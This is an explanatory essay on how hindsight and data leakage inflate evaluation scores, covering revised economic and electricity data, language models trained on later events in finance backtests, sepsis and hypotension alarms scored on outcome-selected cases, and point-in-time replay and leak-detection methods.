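The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without overheating. It is hard to measure in real time because statisticians revise the production figures and economists revise their estimates of the economy's potential. Orphanides applied a rule for setting interest rates to the data the US Federal Reserve had at the time, and the resulting rates differed considerably from those based on revised data. He also found that rules fitted to revised data gave a misleading account of how the Federal Reserve had behaved.

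Suppose a central bank estimates the output gap at −4%, and the estimate is revised years later to −1%. If inflation is unchanged, the revision raises the rule's recommended rate by 1.5 percentage points. A researcher with only the revised figure would conclude that the bank had set rates 1.5 points too low, although it had followed the rule exactly. If the researcher then tested a new recommender on the revised figures, part of its apparent advantage over the bank would come from information the bank could not have had.

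Economists now archive successive data releases, which they call vintages. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) credit Dean Croushore and Tom Stark with the archive that made studies using vintages possible. They also note that Croushore and Stark later found that some published conclusions reversed when they used other vintages.

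Kim and colleagues studied the same problem in electricity grids. European grid operators publish a forecast of the next day's demand. A provisional figure for actual demand appears within an hour of the operating period, and a settled figure follows up to three months later, after re-metering. The average difference between the provisional and settled figures ranges from 0.6% in Hungary to 9.4% in Italy.

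The researchers built a method that corrects the published forecast by learning from its past errors. It takes a weighted average of the published forecast and two corrected versions, and shifts weight towards whichever has recently done best. They then varied which figures the method learned from and which figures they used to score it. The table shows results for four of the seven zones they tested, as the change in mean squared error relative to the published forecast. Negative numbers are improvements.

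| Zone | Learn from provisional, score on provisional | Learn from provisional, score on settled | Learn from settled with no delay, score on settled | Learn from settled after 30 days, score on settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | −10% | +6% | −68% | −50% |
| Germany | −25% | −25% | −53% | −44% |
| Denmark | −0.5% | +0.4% | −12% | −11% |
| Hungary | −57% | −53% | −53% | −47% |

When the method was trained and scored on provisional figures, it improved the forecasts in all seven zones. Scored on settled figures, the same forecasts were better than the original in only four zones, and in Italy a 10% improvement became a 6% deterioration. The method had learned to predict the provisional figure, which in Italy differs greatly from the settled one.

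Changing the weights cannot fix this. If the settled figure is the provisional one plus some amount b, the error of every version k changes from e(k) to e(k) + b. With weights w(k) that add up to one, the error of the average is

Σ w(k) · [e(k) + b] = Σ w(k) · e(k) + b,

so the whole of b remains. In reality the revision is closer to a drifting percentage than to a fixed amount, and Kim and colleagues treat the equation as an idealization.

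The column with no delay shows the results of an evaluation that ignores the publication date and uses the previous day's settled demand, which is not available the next morning. With a more realistic delay of 30 days, the improvement shrinks from 68% to 50% in Italy but falls by only about one percentage point in Denmark. The delay reduced the improvement by 6 to 18 points in the three zones with the largest gains and by less than 3 in the other four. The true reduction may be larger, because settled figures can take 90 days to appear, and four years of data were not enough to test a delay that long.

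In six of the seven zones, month-old settled figures were still more useful for training the method than fresh provisional ones. In Hungary, the two were almost equally useful.

Even this comparison does not exactly reproduce the data operators had. The provisional series contains the values that were on the data platform when someone assembled the archive, and these may differ from the figures published in the first hour.

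### A language model trained on later events

A language model can bring later information into a test even if every input predates the decision. Suppose an analyst gives a model a headline from March 2018 and asks whether the company's shares will rise. If the model's training text runs to 2024, it may include articles about what the shares did next. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. Checking the dates of the input data will not reveal it, because the later information is in the model's parameters.

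The most direct way to measure the effect is to train similar models on text with different cutoff dates. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They used documents from each year to build the material that taught the models to follow instructions, since ready-made material could have contained later knowledge. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

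The models classified 61,290 news items about companies from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. A simulated portfolio bought the shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. In the date-limited test, the model with a cutoff in the previous year classified each year's news. In the unrestricted test, the 2024 model classified all the news.

The portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns vary, was 3.20 with date-limited models and 3.65 with the 2024 model. The next-day return associated with a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the signal rose from 0.283% to 0.330%. Hindsight therefore seems to have raised the first measure by about 14% and the second by about 17%, but most of the predictive power remained without it.

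Yan and colleagues also report a look-ahead premium of 26.4 basis points, which sounds much larger but measures something else. They split the 2024 model's signal s(b) into the date-limited model's signal s(f) and the difference between the two, and estimated

next-day return = β₁ · s(f) + β₂ · [s(b) − s(f)] + company and date effects + error.

The premium is the return associated with a typical difference between the two models' outputs. It shows that the 2024 model tended to be right when the two differed. The whole test was inflated by a different amount, 4.7 basis points.

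The 2024 model may also be slightly better overall, as it averaged 41.8 on general language tests, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues consider data quality an unlikely explanation, since each model was trained on the same amount of text. PIT, a second family of date-limited models, also showed a premium. A third, ChronoGPT, showed no significant premium, but its predictions were weak, and a model that can barely use the news may also be unable to use what its training data contained about later events.

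*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared whole trading systems over two six-month periods in which holding the same five technology stocks earned about 25%. The ordinary models' training text covered the first period but essentially none of the second. The commercial Pitinf models have a training cutoff of January 2020, before both periods. The table shows each system's return in percentage points above or below that of buying and holding.

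| Model or rule | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 |

DeepSeek's advantage disappeared once the test moved past its training text, while the date-limited model performed about the same as before. This would be expected if DeepSeek's earlier success came from memory. But two trading rules that use no information about the future, buying recent losers and trading at random, also dropped by more than 10 points, so a change in the market can account for a large part of such a drop. With five stocks and two half-years, the experiment is too small to show how much of DeepSeek's 22-point drop was due to hindsight. Benhenda presents it as a proof of concept and calls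 for tests with more stocks, sectors and periods.

Training a date-limited copy of every model is expensive, so some researchers try to suppress the memory instead. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, run a model twice for each word it produces, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out what it remembers about the company and date. They then combine the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word:

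adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory.

The strength α is higher on dates for which the model is unusually confident without any data. Across five large stocks from 2010 to 2020, the correction cut the average return by 67.1% for the most affected model, 45.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19.1% for Phi-4.

These cuts do not measure how much hindsight had inflated the returns. Even before the correction, Qwen2.5-14B had earned less than a buy-and-hold investor on all five stocks, so it was hardly trading on a detailed memory of prices. The stocks rose enormously over the decade, so any change that made the model hold less of them would have reduced its return. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how much of a return came from memory and how much from reasoning.

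They also checked whether results from 2010 to 2020 predicted how eleven models would rank in 2025, after all of their training cutoffs. The average rank correlation was 0.78 without any correction and 0.85 with it. Two simpler remedies lowered the correlation: hiding company names reduced it to 0.55, and a stronger instruction not to use later knowledge reduced it to 0.48. These results come from one fund, one year and a single run per model, but they are a reason not to assume that telling a model to ignore later knowledge will work.

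The remaining option is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff. Li and colleagues consider such periods too short for reliable conclusions about trading. Waiting lengthens this period only if the developer keeps the same model, because a replacement trained on newer text has a later cutoff.

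## Scores taken at moments and on cases chosen with hindsight

An evaluation can give a model only the data available at decision time and still rely on hindsight if the evaluator must know the outcome to choose which predictions to score. For example, an evaluator may score only the predictions a hospital model made exactly six hours before each patient fell ill, or leave out patients whose condition was hard to classify. Ward staff could not have identified those moments or patients in advance.

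### Two measures of accuracy

Many hospital models calculate a risk score and sound an alarm when it passes a threshold. Researchers usually judge these models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case, such as a patient who develops the illness, has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

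The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be right. It depends on the sensitivity (the share of cases with an alarm), the specificity (the share of non-cases without one) and the proportion p of cases in the group:

positive predictive value = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, its alarms are right 80% of the time when half the patients are cases, but only 17% of the time when 5% are. The AUROC does not depend on the proportion of patients who are cases, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But a nurse deciding whether to act on an alarm needs the positive predictive value, the proportion of alarms that are right.

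### Predicting what the doctors already suspect

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records-software company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used tools for predicting sepsis in US hospitals. It uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of six. The researchers took each patient's highest score before a cutoff in the stay, and varied that cutoff.

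| Predictions counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it is a poor measure of prediction. The second row is the usual test, but in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. These are all common responses to suspected sepsis, and Kamran and colleagues took the first such order as a sign that a doctor had recognized the danger. Before that order, the model did no better than chance. An alert was right 5% of the time, about the same as the share of all hospitalizations with sepsis.

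Treatment orders reflect what doctors suspect, and antibiotics are among the model's inputs. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 9:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The score rises at 9:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 10:00. The usual test counts this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes ahead. Checking the timestamps would not reveal a problem, because the orders were already in the record at 9:20. But the doctor had already started treatment, so the alert came too late to help.

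The model's use of orders may not explain the whole drop. Earlier predictions also use less data. The median sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis early.

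### One model scored in three ways

A model that runs all day produces many scores per patient, and researchers disagree about which ones to count. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tested how much this matters. They trained a neural network on US intensive-care records to estimate, every hour, the risk that sepsis would begin within the next six hours. They then applied it to 40,132 intensive-care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin, 10.3% of them with sepsis, and scored it in three ways:

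- Fixed-horizon scoring uses one prediction per patient, in this case six hours before sepsis began.
- Peak scoring uses each patient's highest score before sepsis began.
- Continuous scoring uses every hourly prediction, and counts an hour as a case only if sepsis began within the next six hours.

On the Berlin data, the AUROC was 0.61 with fixed-horizon scoring, 0.67 with continuous scoring and about the same with peak scoring.

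The result also depends on where the evaluator ends the records of patients who never developed sepsis, since they have no onset time. One option is to end each record at the last available data, at discharge or after seven days. Another, called onset matching, gives each of these patients the onset time of a randomly chosen sepsis patient. The table shows how much onset matching changed the AUROC.

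| Scoring | US test data | Berlin data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-horizon | −0.14 | Little change |
| Peak | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Continuous | −0.06 | Little change |

Without matching, fixed-horizon scoring compares patients who are about to develop sepsis with patients who may be about to leave intensive care. The second group is usually stable by then, so the two are easy to tell apart, which raises the AUROC. Peak scoring lowers it, because a patient who stays for a week without sepsis has more chances of a high score than one who develops sepsis on the second day, even if the scores only vary at random.

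The same effect may have lowered the Epic results, because Kamran and colleagues also used peak scores and describe no onset matching. Half of their sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. This difference could help explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5.

Do and colleagues prefer continuous scoring without matching, because hospitals run such models continuously. Fixed-horizon scoring requires knowing when sepsis will begin, and peak scoring shows whether an alarm ever sounded but not how often. At a threshold that caught 80% of the Berlin cases, the alarm sounded 0.74 times an hour for patients with sepsis and 0.55 times an hour for patients without it. Silencing it for four hours after each alarm reduced the rates to 0.18 and 0.14.

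Even continuous scoring can give a model credit for predictions made after the doctors have acted. Under the definition Do and colleagues used, sepsis can begin up to 24 hours after the first antibiotics. Their model's inputs also show which tests are missing, and so which ones the staff chose to run. A hospital that wants to know whether a model would alert its doctors to something new should score it continuously and count only predictions made before the first treatment order, as Kamran and colleagues did.

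### Leaving out the gray zone

Researchers evaluated the Hypotension Prediction Index, an alarm meant mainly for use during surgery, on cases they had selected by outcome. Its manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, defines hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Low pressure during surgery is associated with kidney and heart damage. The index combines 23 features of the arterial pressure wave into a number from 0 to 100, and the alarm usually sounds at 85. In the original 2018 validation, the index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.95.

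Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, found this hard to believe. At one threshold, the index seemed to catch more than 60% of hypotensive events with almost no false alarms. They traced the likely cause to the way its developers had chosen the cases:

- A positive case was the moment 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension began, whatever the pressure was at that moment.
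- A negative case was the middle of a 30-minute period, well away from any hypotension, in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg throughout.

Every negative case therefore had a current pressure above 75, so a rule that predicted hypotension whenever the pressure was below 75 would never give a false alarm. Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022) point out in their editorial *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* that the data left out, for example, a patient whose pressure rises from 70 to 80 over the next 15 minutes.

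Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated the effect on a rule that uses only the current pressure. Selecting cases in this way raised the rule's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.93 and the specificity of a threshold of 75 from about 70% to 100%. Because the index's formula is secret, the simulation could not show how much the selection had raised the index's own scores. The developers had also trained the index on such cases, and Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that it had learned little beyond the current pressure.

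Choosing cases by outcome also makes the positive predictive value nearly meaningless. The original study reported 93.2% at one threshold, and a later study by Ranucci and colleagues reported 12.6% at another. Neither number is the chance that an alarm during surgery is right, because the researchers determined how common events were in the data when they selected events and non-events.

### Comparing the index with the pressure on the monitor

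An anesthesiologist can already see the current pressure on the monitor, so the index is useful only if it adds information. *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in 100 patients. The AUROC for predicting hypotension within five minutes was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for current pressure. The index's alarm agreed 97% of the time with a pressure alarm set at 73 mmHg. About 32% of the index's alarms were correct, compared with 33% for a pressure alarm set at 72 mmHg.

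*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and current pressure in the same study. The AUROC depends only on how a measure ranks the cases, so two measures that rank them in nearly the same order will have nearly the same AUROC.

In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), a group that included Edwards employees, reanalyzed data from 2,022 patients. They first selected cases as in the original validation. They then repeated the test without a gray zone, starting from every usable reading outside a hypotensive event and checking whether hypotension followed. The table shows the AUROC for patients with an arterial catheter.

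| Minutes ahead | Index, original selection | Index, forward test | Current pressure, forward test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately regardless of method. The original selection inflated the AUROC much less than the simulation had suggested, but current blood pressure alone predicted hypotension at least as well as the index did.

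They object that this comparison is misleading because any slowly changing measurement predicts its own future. Heart rate, for example, predicted whether it would be below 60 ten minutes later with an AUROC of 0.973. This is true, but it doesn't show that the index adds anything to the pressure. They also point out that the index does not simply copy the pressure, since it ranged from 7 to 98 at 75 mmHg, but in these data such differences did not raise the AUROC.

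Their most practical objection is that treating every patient whose pressure reaches 72 would overtreat, since only 18% of readings of 72 led to hypotension within 15 minutes. In Mulder's study, however, the index's alarm was wrong about as often as a pressure alarm at 72. Davies and colleagues also report that the index classified readings better than a pressure threshold, with a net improvement of 7.6% when false alarms and missed events count equally. Five of the fourteen authors worked for Edwards, and most of the others had received money from the company. These ties are no reason to reject the data, which include the strongest evidence against the index's added value.

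Another apparent advantage of the index came from a difference in alarm settings. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) studied 91 patients whose anesthesiologists could not see the index. The monitor's pop-up warning, which appears after the index has stayed at 85 or above for 40 seconds, was right 56% of the time. A pressure alarm at 72 was right 27% of the time, but it had no 40-second delay. When the researchers added one, the difference disappeared. The correct pop-up warnings came on average only 2.6 minutes before hypotension began, so a high AUROC at 15 minutes does not mean staff get 15 minutes' warning.

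Hiding the index matters because an anesthesiologist who sees a warning may treat the patient and prevent the hypotension. The evaluation then counts a useful warning as a false alarm. Michard and colleagues allow for this and estimate that between one third and two thirds of the index's alerts are false.

### What happened in the trials

Care guided by the index has often, but not always, reduced hypotension in randomized trials. Wijeysundera and colleagues count three early trials (267 patients in total) in which it reduced hypotension and one (214 patients) in which it did not. The anesthesiologists in the unsuccessful trial often did not follow the alerts, according to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*. One of the successful trials, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021), also found more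 high blood pressure in the index group, a possible sign of overtreatment.

Two later trials found large reductions in hypotension. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (2025), a pilot trial in head and neck surgery with 25 patients per group, reported a median total time with hypotension of 7 minutes with the index and 46 minutes with standard care. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* (2026) analyzed 96 women having cesarean sections. The average shortfall below 65 mmHg over the whole operation was 0.24 mmHg with the index and 1.67 mmHg without it, and the index group had less nausea and vomiting.

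Trials that tested whether the index reduces serious complications have been disappointing. The largest, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), randomized patients at 28 hospitals and analyzed 917. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the standard-care group. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.54 to 1.49, so the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit or substantial harm. The researchers did not record blood pressure during surgery or whether staff followed the protocol, so they cannot tell whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or preventing it did not help.

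A smaller trial suggests that preventing hypotension may not be enough to prevent kidney injury. According to *Year in Review 2025*, Habicher and colleagues randomized 150 lung-surgery patients and found less hypotension with the index, but kidney injury in 5 of 75 patients compared with 3 of 71 under standard care. There were too few kidney injuries to show a difference in either direction. Edwards's own multicenter trial might have added evidence, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial* lists it as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled.

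A large trial of a different model had a similar result. Staff used a prediction made before surgery to set each patient's blood pressure target. *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) reports that the trial was meant to include 5,000 patients but stopped early for futility. Average disability scores after six months were 17.7 with the personalized targets and 18.2 with routine care.

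Even the successful trials do not show that the index predicts hypotension better than current blood pressure does. Staff in the index groups often also followed a treatment protocol, and they may have paid closer attention to blood pressure. Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2026) pooled the trials in abdominal surgery in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*. They consider the clinical relevance of the reductions in hypotension uncertain because the trials were not blinded and had a high risk of bias. A fairer test would give the comparison group a pressure alarm at about 72 mmHg. Michard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such studies were under way.

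### How removing ambiguous cases improves a score

An invented example shows the effect of each kind of exclusion separately. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a patient's current pressure is below 75 mmHg. An evaluator takes 1,000 readings and looks up what each patient's pressure was 15 minutes after the reading.

| Pressure 15 minutes later | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65 (hypotension) | 70 | 30 |
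| 65 to 75 | 150 | 50 |
| Above 75 | 60 | 640 |

The evaluator first counts all the readings, then drops those with a later pressure of 65 to 75. The last count also leaves out the remaining non-events with a current pressure below 75, following the rule for negative cases in the index's validation. For the AUROC in the table, the alarm is a score with two values, and a tie counts as half a win.

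| Readings counted | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 70% | 77% | 0.73 | 25% |
| Without later pressures of 65 to 75 | 70% | 91% | 0.81 | 54% |
| Also without non-events that had an alarm | 70% | 100% | 0.85 | 100% |

The alarm is the same in every row. In the operating room it would sound 280 times, and 210 of those alarms would be false. In 150 of the false alarms, the patient's later pressure was 65 to 75, which is close to hypotension. An evaluator may reasonably consider these less serious than the other 60, but should report them separately rather than leave them out. When the alarm sounds, the anesthesiologist has to decide whether to give a drug before knowing which of the three groups the patient will end up in.

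## Replaying past decisions with only what was known then

Point-in-time replay is an offline test that gives the model only the data available at the time of each past decision. The evaluator goes through the record in order, asks the model for a recommendation at each decision, and reveals the outcome only after the model has answered. Most of the work is reconstructing which data had arrived by each decision time.

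### The procedure

1. Fix the decision time. If the operator must decide by 6:00 each morning, list every morning in the test period, including the uneventful ones.
2. Give every value two timestamps, one for when the event happened and one for when the value became available.
3. For each input, take the latest value that had become available by the decision time.
4. Use archived forecasts and first releases. A revised figure replaces the first release only from the date of the revision.
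5. Keep the delays and gaps. If a sensor was down that morning, leave the reading blank and let the model cope, as it would have to in live operation.
6. Fit everything on the past. This covers the model, the averages used for scaling, the rule for filling gaps and any alarm threshold. The outcomes of recent decisions stay out of the training data until they became known.
7. Record a recommendation for every decision on the list. The sepsis results showed how much a score can depend on which predictions the evaluator counts.
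8. Only then bring in the late measurements, and use them only for the score.

Database engineers call the third step an as-of join. For revised figures, *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) writes it down exactly. Each archived record holds a value x together with the first date v and the last date u on which x was the current figure. A forecast made on date o uses the record for which

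v ≤ o ≤ u.

The model must not receive u as an input if it lies after o, because it would show that a revision was coming.

Records that people edit also need to be restored to their state at decision time. If a technician opens a repair ticket on Monday and fills in the cause on Friday, a replay of Tuesday needs the ticket with the cause still blank. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026), a paper on testing software agents on company records, calls for undoing such edits within each record and then showing each person only what that person had permission to see.

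The date a cache was built is a poor guide to whether it is valid for replaying past decisions. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) points out that a cache built after the study period can be valid if every entry records when the system observed it and the replay filters on that time. A cache built before the test may still contain entries from after a particular decision.

The following table shows one row of data for the invented chiller plant, where the operator decides at 6:00 on a Tuesday.

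| Field | Value in the database today | When that value became available | Value in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at noon | 31 °C, measured | Tuesday, 12:00 | 27 °C, forecast issued at 5:00 |
| Monday's electricity use | 41.8 MWh, corrected | Three weeks later | 40.2 MWh, first reading |
| Cooling load at 5:30 | 2.9 MW, interpolated between 5:00 and 7:00 | Tuesday, 7:00 | Blank (last reading 2.6 MW at 5:00) |
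| Laboratory test of Monday's water sample | Normal | Wednesday | Blank |
| Average load, used for scaling | 3.3 MW, whole year | End of the year | 2.8 MW, up to Monday |

With the measured temperature, the recommender would start the second chiller, at a cost of 100. With the forecast, it might leave the chiller off, and the replay would then record a cost of 200 because the day turned out hot.

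### What each method may know

When a replay compares several methods, readers need to know whether they all had the same information. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report this in an information-access table in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*. They replayed stock orders on three public retail datasets. In each period, a method chose a forecast and turned it into an order, and capacity limits reduced the order if necessary. The software revealed the demand only after these steps. They also used sales from before the test to choose which products to include, so that later sales could not influence the selection.

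Five of the table's eight rows, slightly simplified, are:

| Method | Knowledge of current stock | Forecasts | Information from the test period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast model with the smallest past error | Inventory, backlog, orders under way | Current period | None | Deployable |
| One-step planner | Inventory, backlog, orders under way | Current period | None | Deployable |
| Multi-period planner | Inventory, backlog, orders under way | All periods ahead | None | Deployable |
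| Quick diagnostic | One-period approximation | Current period | Demand and order shortfalls | Retrospective only |
| Oracle | Varies | Actual demand | Future demand and outcomes | Oracle only |

The quick diagnostic ranks the methods without a full replay. It picked the same winner as the full replay in 55.0% of cases, and a method that cost the same in 79.5%. A company could not use it to choose a method in advance, because it needs demand figures that do not exist yet, and the label makes that clear.

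Of the deployable methods in the table, the multi-period planner receives forecasts for all the periods ahead, so any advantage over the one-step planner may come partly from the longer forecasts. Xu and colleagues leave this question unresolved. The extra information did not always help, since the multi-period planner cost 7.6% more than a simple reference method on one dataset when capacity was tight.

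*Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (Arya, Soale and Moradi Rekabdarkolaee, 2026) clearly labels its hindsight benchmarks. It compares rules for choosing how much nitrogen fertilizer to apply to corn, using trials from 2014 to 2016 in eight Midwestern states. The trials tested 16 treatments side by side on small blocks of land. A rule's regret is the difference in yield between the best treatment on a block and the treatment the rule chose for that block.

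Some of the rules chose a treatment using that same year's yields. Arya and colleagues put these in a separate table and call them not deployable, because a farmer applies the nitrogen before the harvest shows which treatment was best. The table below combines two of their tests. In the second, they held out one block from each trial, chose treatments using the remaining blocks, and scored those choices on the held-out block.

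| Rule | Yields used to choose the treatment | Regret, all blocks (bushels per acre) | Regret, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treatment everywhere | All years | 18.32 | 18.97 |
| One treatment everywhere, updated yearly | Earlier years | 18.32 | 18.80 |
| Proposed method | All years | 13.58 | 18.64 |
| Best treatment for each site and year (hindsight) | Same year | 8.88 | 19.52 |

The same paper uses the word "deployable" less reliably, applying it to the first and third rules even though both use yields from all three years to make recommendations for 2014. On the held-out blocks, the proposed method's lead over a single treatment shrank from 4.74 bushels to 0.33. The hindsight rule lost its lead, because much of its apparent advantage had come from choosing the best treatments using the same blocks on which it was evaluated.

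Arya and colleagues conclude that the benefits of their method persist out of sample. The yield benefit barely does, but the method still recommended 192 pounds of nitrogen per acre instead of 250 for almost the same harvest. Even the held-out test is not a point-in-time replay, because the other blocks of each trial grew in the same season and their yields became known no earlier than the held-out yields.

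### Finding leaks

Leaks are easiest to notice when they give a model a perfect score. In *When Administrative Networks Fail*, Paz (2025) predicted which civil engineering students at an Argentine university would drop out, using records of 1,343 students' first three semesters. An early version had an AUROC of 1.00, so Paz looked for inputs with a suspiciously strong link to the outcome.

Two fields together revealed which students had dropped out, since the study defined dropouts as students who left without graduating. The first recorded whether a student was still enrolled after the third semester. None of the students still enrolled at that point had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the others. The second recorded whether the student had graduated. Without these two fields, the AUROC was 0.978.

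This is still very high, and a leak may remain. The most important input in the corrected model is the date of the student's last activity. Paz states that all inputs stop at the end of the third semester, but a database normally overwrites such a date whenever the student does something new. A date from the fifth year would show that the student had stayed. Paz also tested each year's intake with a model trained on all the others, including later ones whose outcomes nobody would have known yet.

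An evaluator can also add a leak on purpose to measure how much it inflates the score. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* predicts from one week of activity whether students will pass a course. The AUROC was 0.715 with the cutoff enforced and 0.967 with later records included. Adding later coursework alone raised it to 0.962. Even with eight weeks of legitimate data, a model without later records reached only 0.860. The scores with the cutoff enforced may still be too high, because the study split students at random and not by date, so the model could learn from the same course runs on which it was tested.

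Leaking later information into a model does not always raise its score noticeably. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) trained models to recommend one of five actions for a student, such as a reminder or a call from a tutor. Atkinson wrote a rule that used the student's final result to determine the correct action. A version of the model that was deliberately given the final result agreed with the rule 99.4% to 99.9% of the time, while the version without it agreed 99.8% of the time on day 14 and 89.9% on day 112.

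On day 14 the leak therefore made almost no difference. Always choosing the most common action would have been right for 91.8% of students, and the rule depends largely on marks and late submissions, which the clean model also receives. An evaluator who compared the two versions only on that day might have concluded that including the final result was harmless. Agreement with the rule is also weak evidence that the advice would help students, since nobody had checked the rule against advisers' decisions or tested its effect. The clean version did not rely only on past data either, because Atkinson scaled the inputs with ranges taken from the full student population.

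A more dependable test does not involve the score at all. Compute every input twice, once from the full archive and once from a copy without anything dated at or after the decision time. If any value differs, the input uses the future. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), about a system for detecting money laundering, writes this as

f(e, E) = f(e, {e′ ∈ E : time of e′ < t}),

where f is the input, e the transaction at time t and E the full stream of transactions. The system's developers run such checks automatically. They also compare the inputs that the offline and live software calculate, and stop the build if the two disagree. Among the errors the paper describes is an invented history of one earlier event for every new account. For data that arrive late, the copy must leave out values by availability time, or the test will miss them.

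Another test is to delay each input in turn, by an hour, a day or a week, and see how the score changes. If a short delay causes a large drop, the evaluator should find out when the input really became available. The drop alone doesn't prove there is a leak, because some legitimate inputs, such as blood pressure readings, lose much of their value within an hour.

*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a delay test on a public benchmark. One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict which Reddit forums each user will post in. Each day, the model makes a forecast, the benchmark scores it, and the model then receives the correct answer to use in later forecasts. According to the documentation, each answer describes the week after its date. Wang and colleagues compared the answers with the posts on each surrounding day and found that each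 answer describes a single day, five days after its date. The model received each answer the day after its date, before the posts existed.

This turned a forecast six days ahead into a forecast one day ahead. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a method that repeats the latest answer scored 0.369 with the leak and about 0.31 when it received each answer only after the day it described. Releasing the answers three days after their date removed about 90% of the inflation, although the model still had access to future answers. A score that levels off as the delay grows therefore doesn't prove that the leak is gone.

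All four datasets in the audit leaked. In one, on trade between countries, every transaction in a year has the same timestamp as the forecast for that year, so a check that accepts records dated no later than the decision would accept them all. A method that added up the year's trade scored a perfect 1.000, but it scored 0.855 when it had only the previous year's trade.

The leaks also changed which methods looked best. On a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions, one version of the leading method fell from first place to seventh after the correction. Wang and colleagues corrected the training data as well as the test data. A model trained with early answers learns to rely on them, so if they were removed only from the test data, the change in its score would reflect their sudden absence as well as the leak.

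### Where a replay falls short

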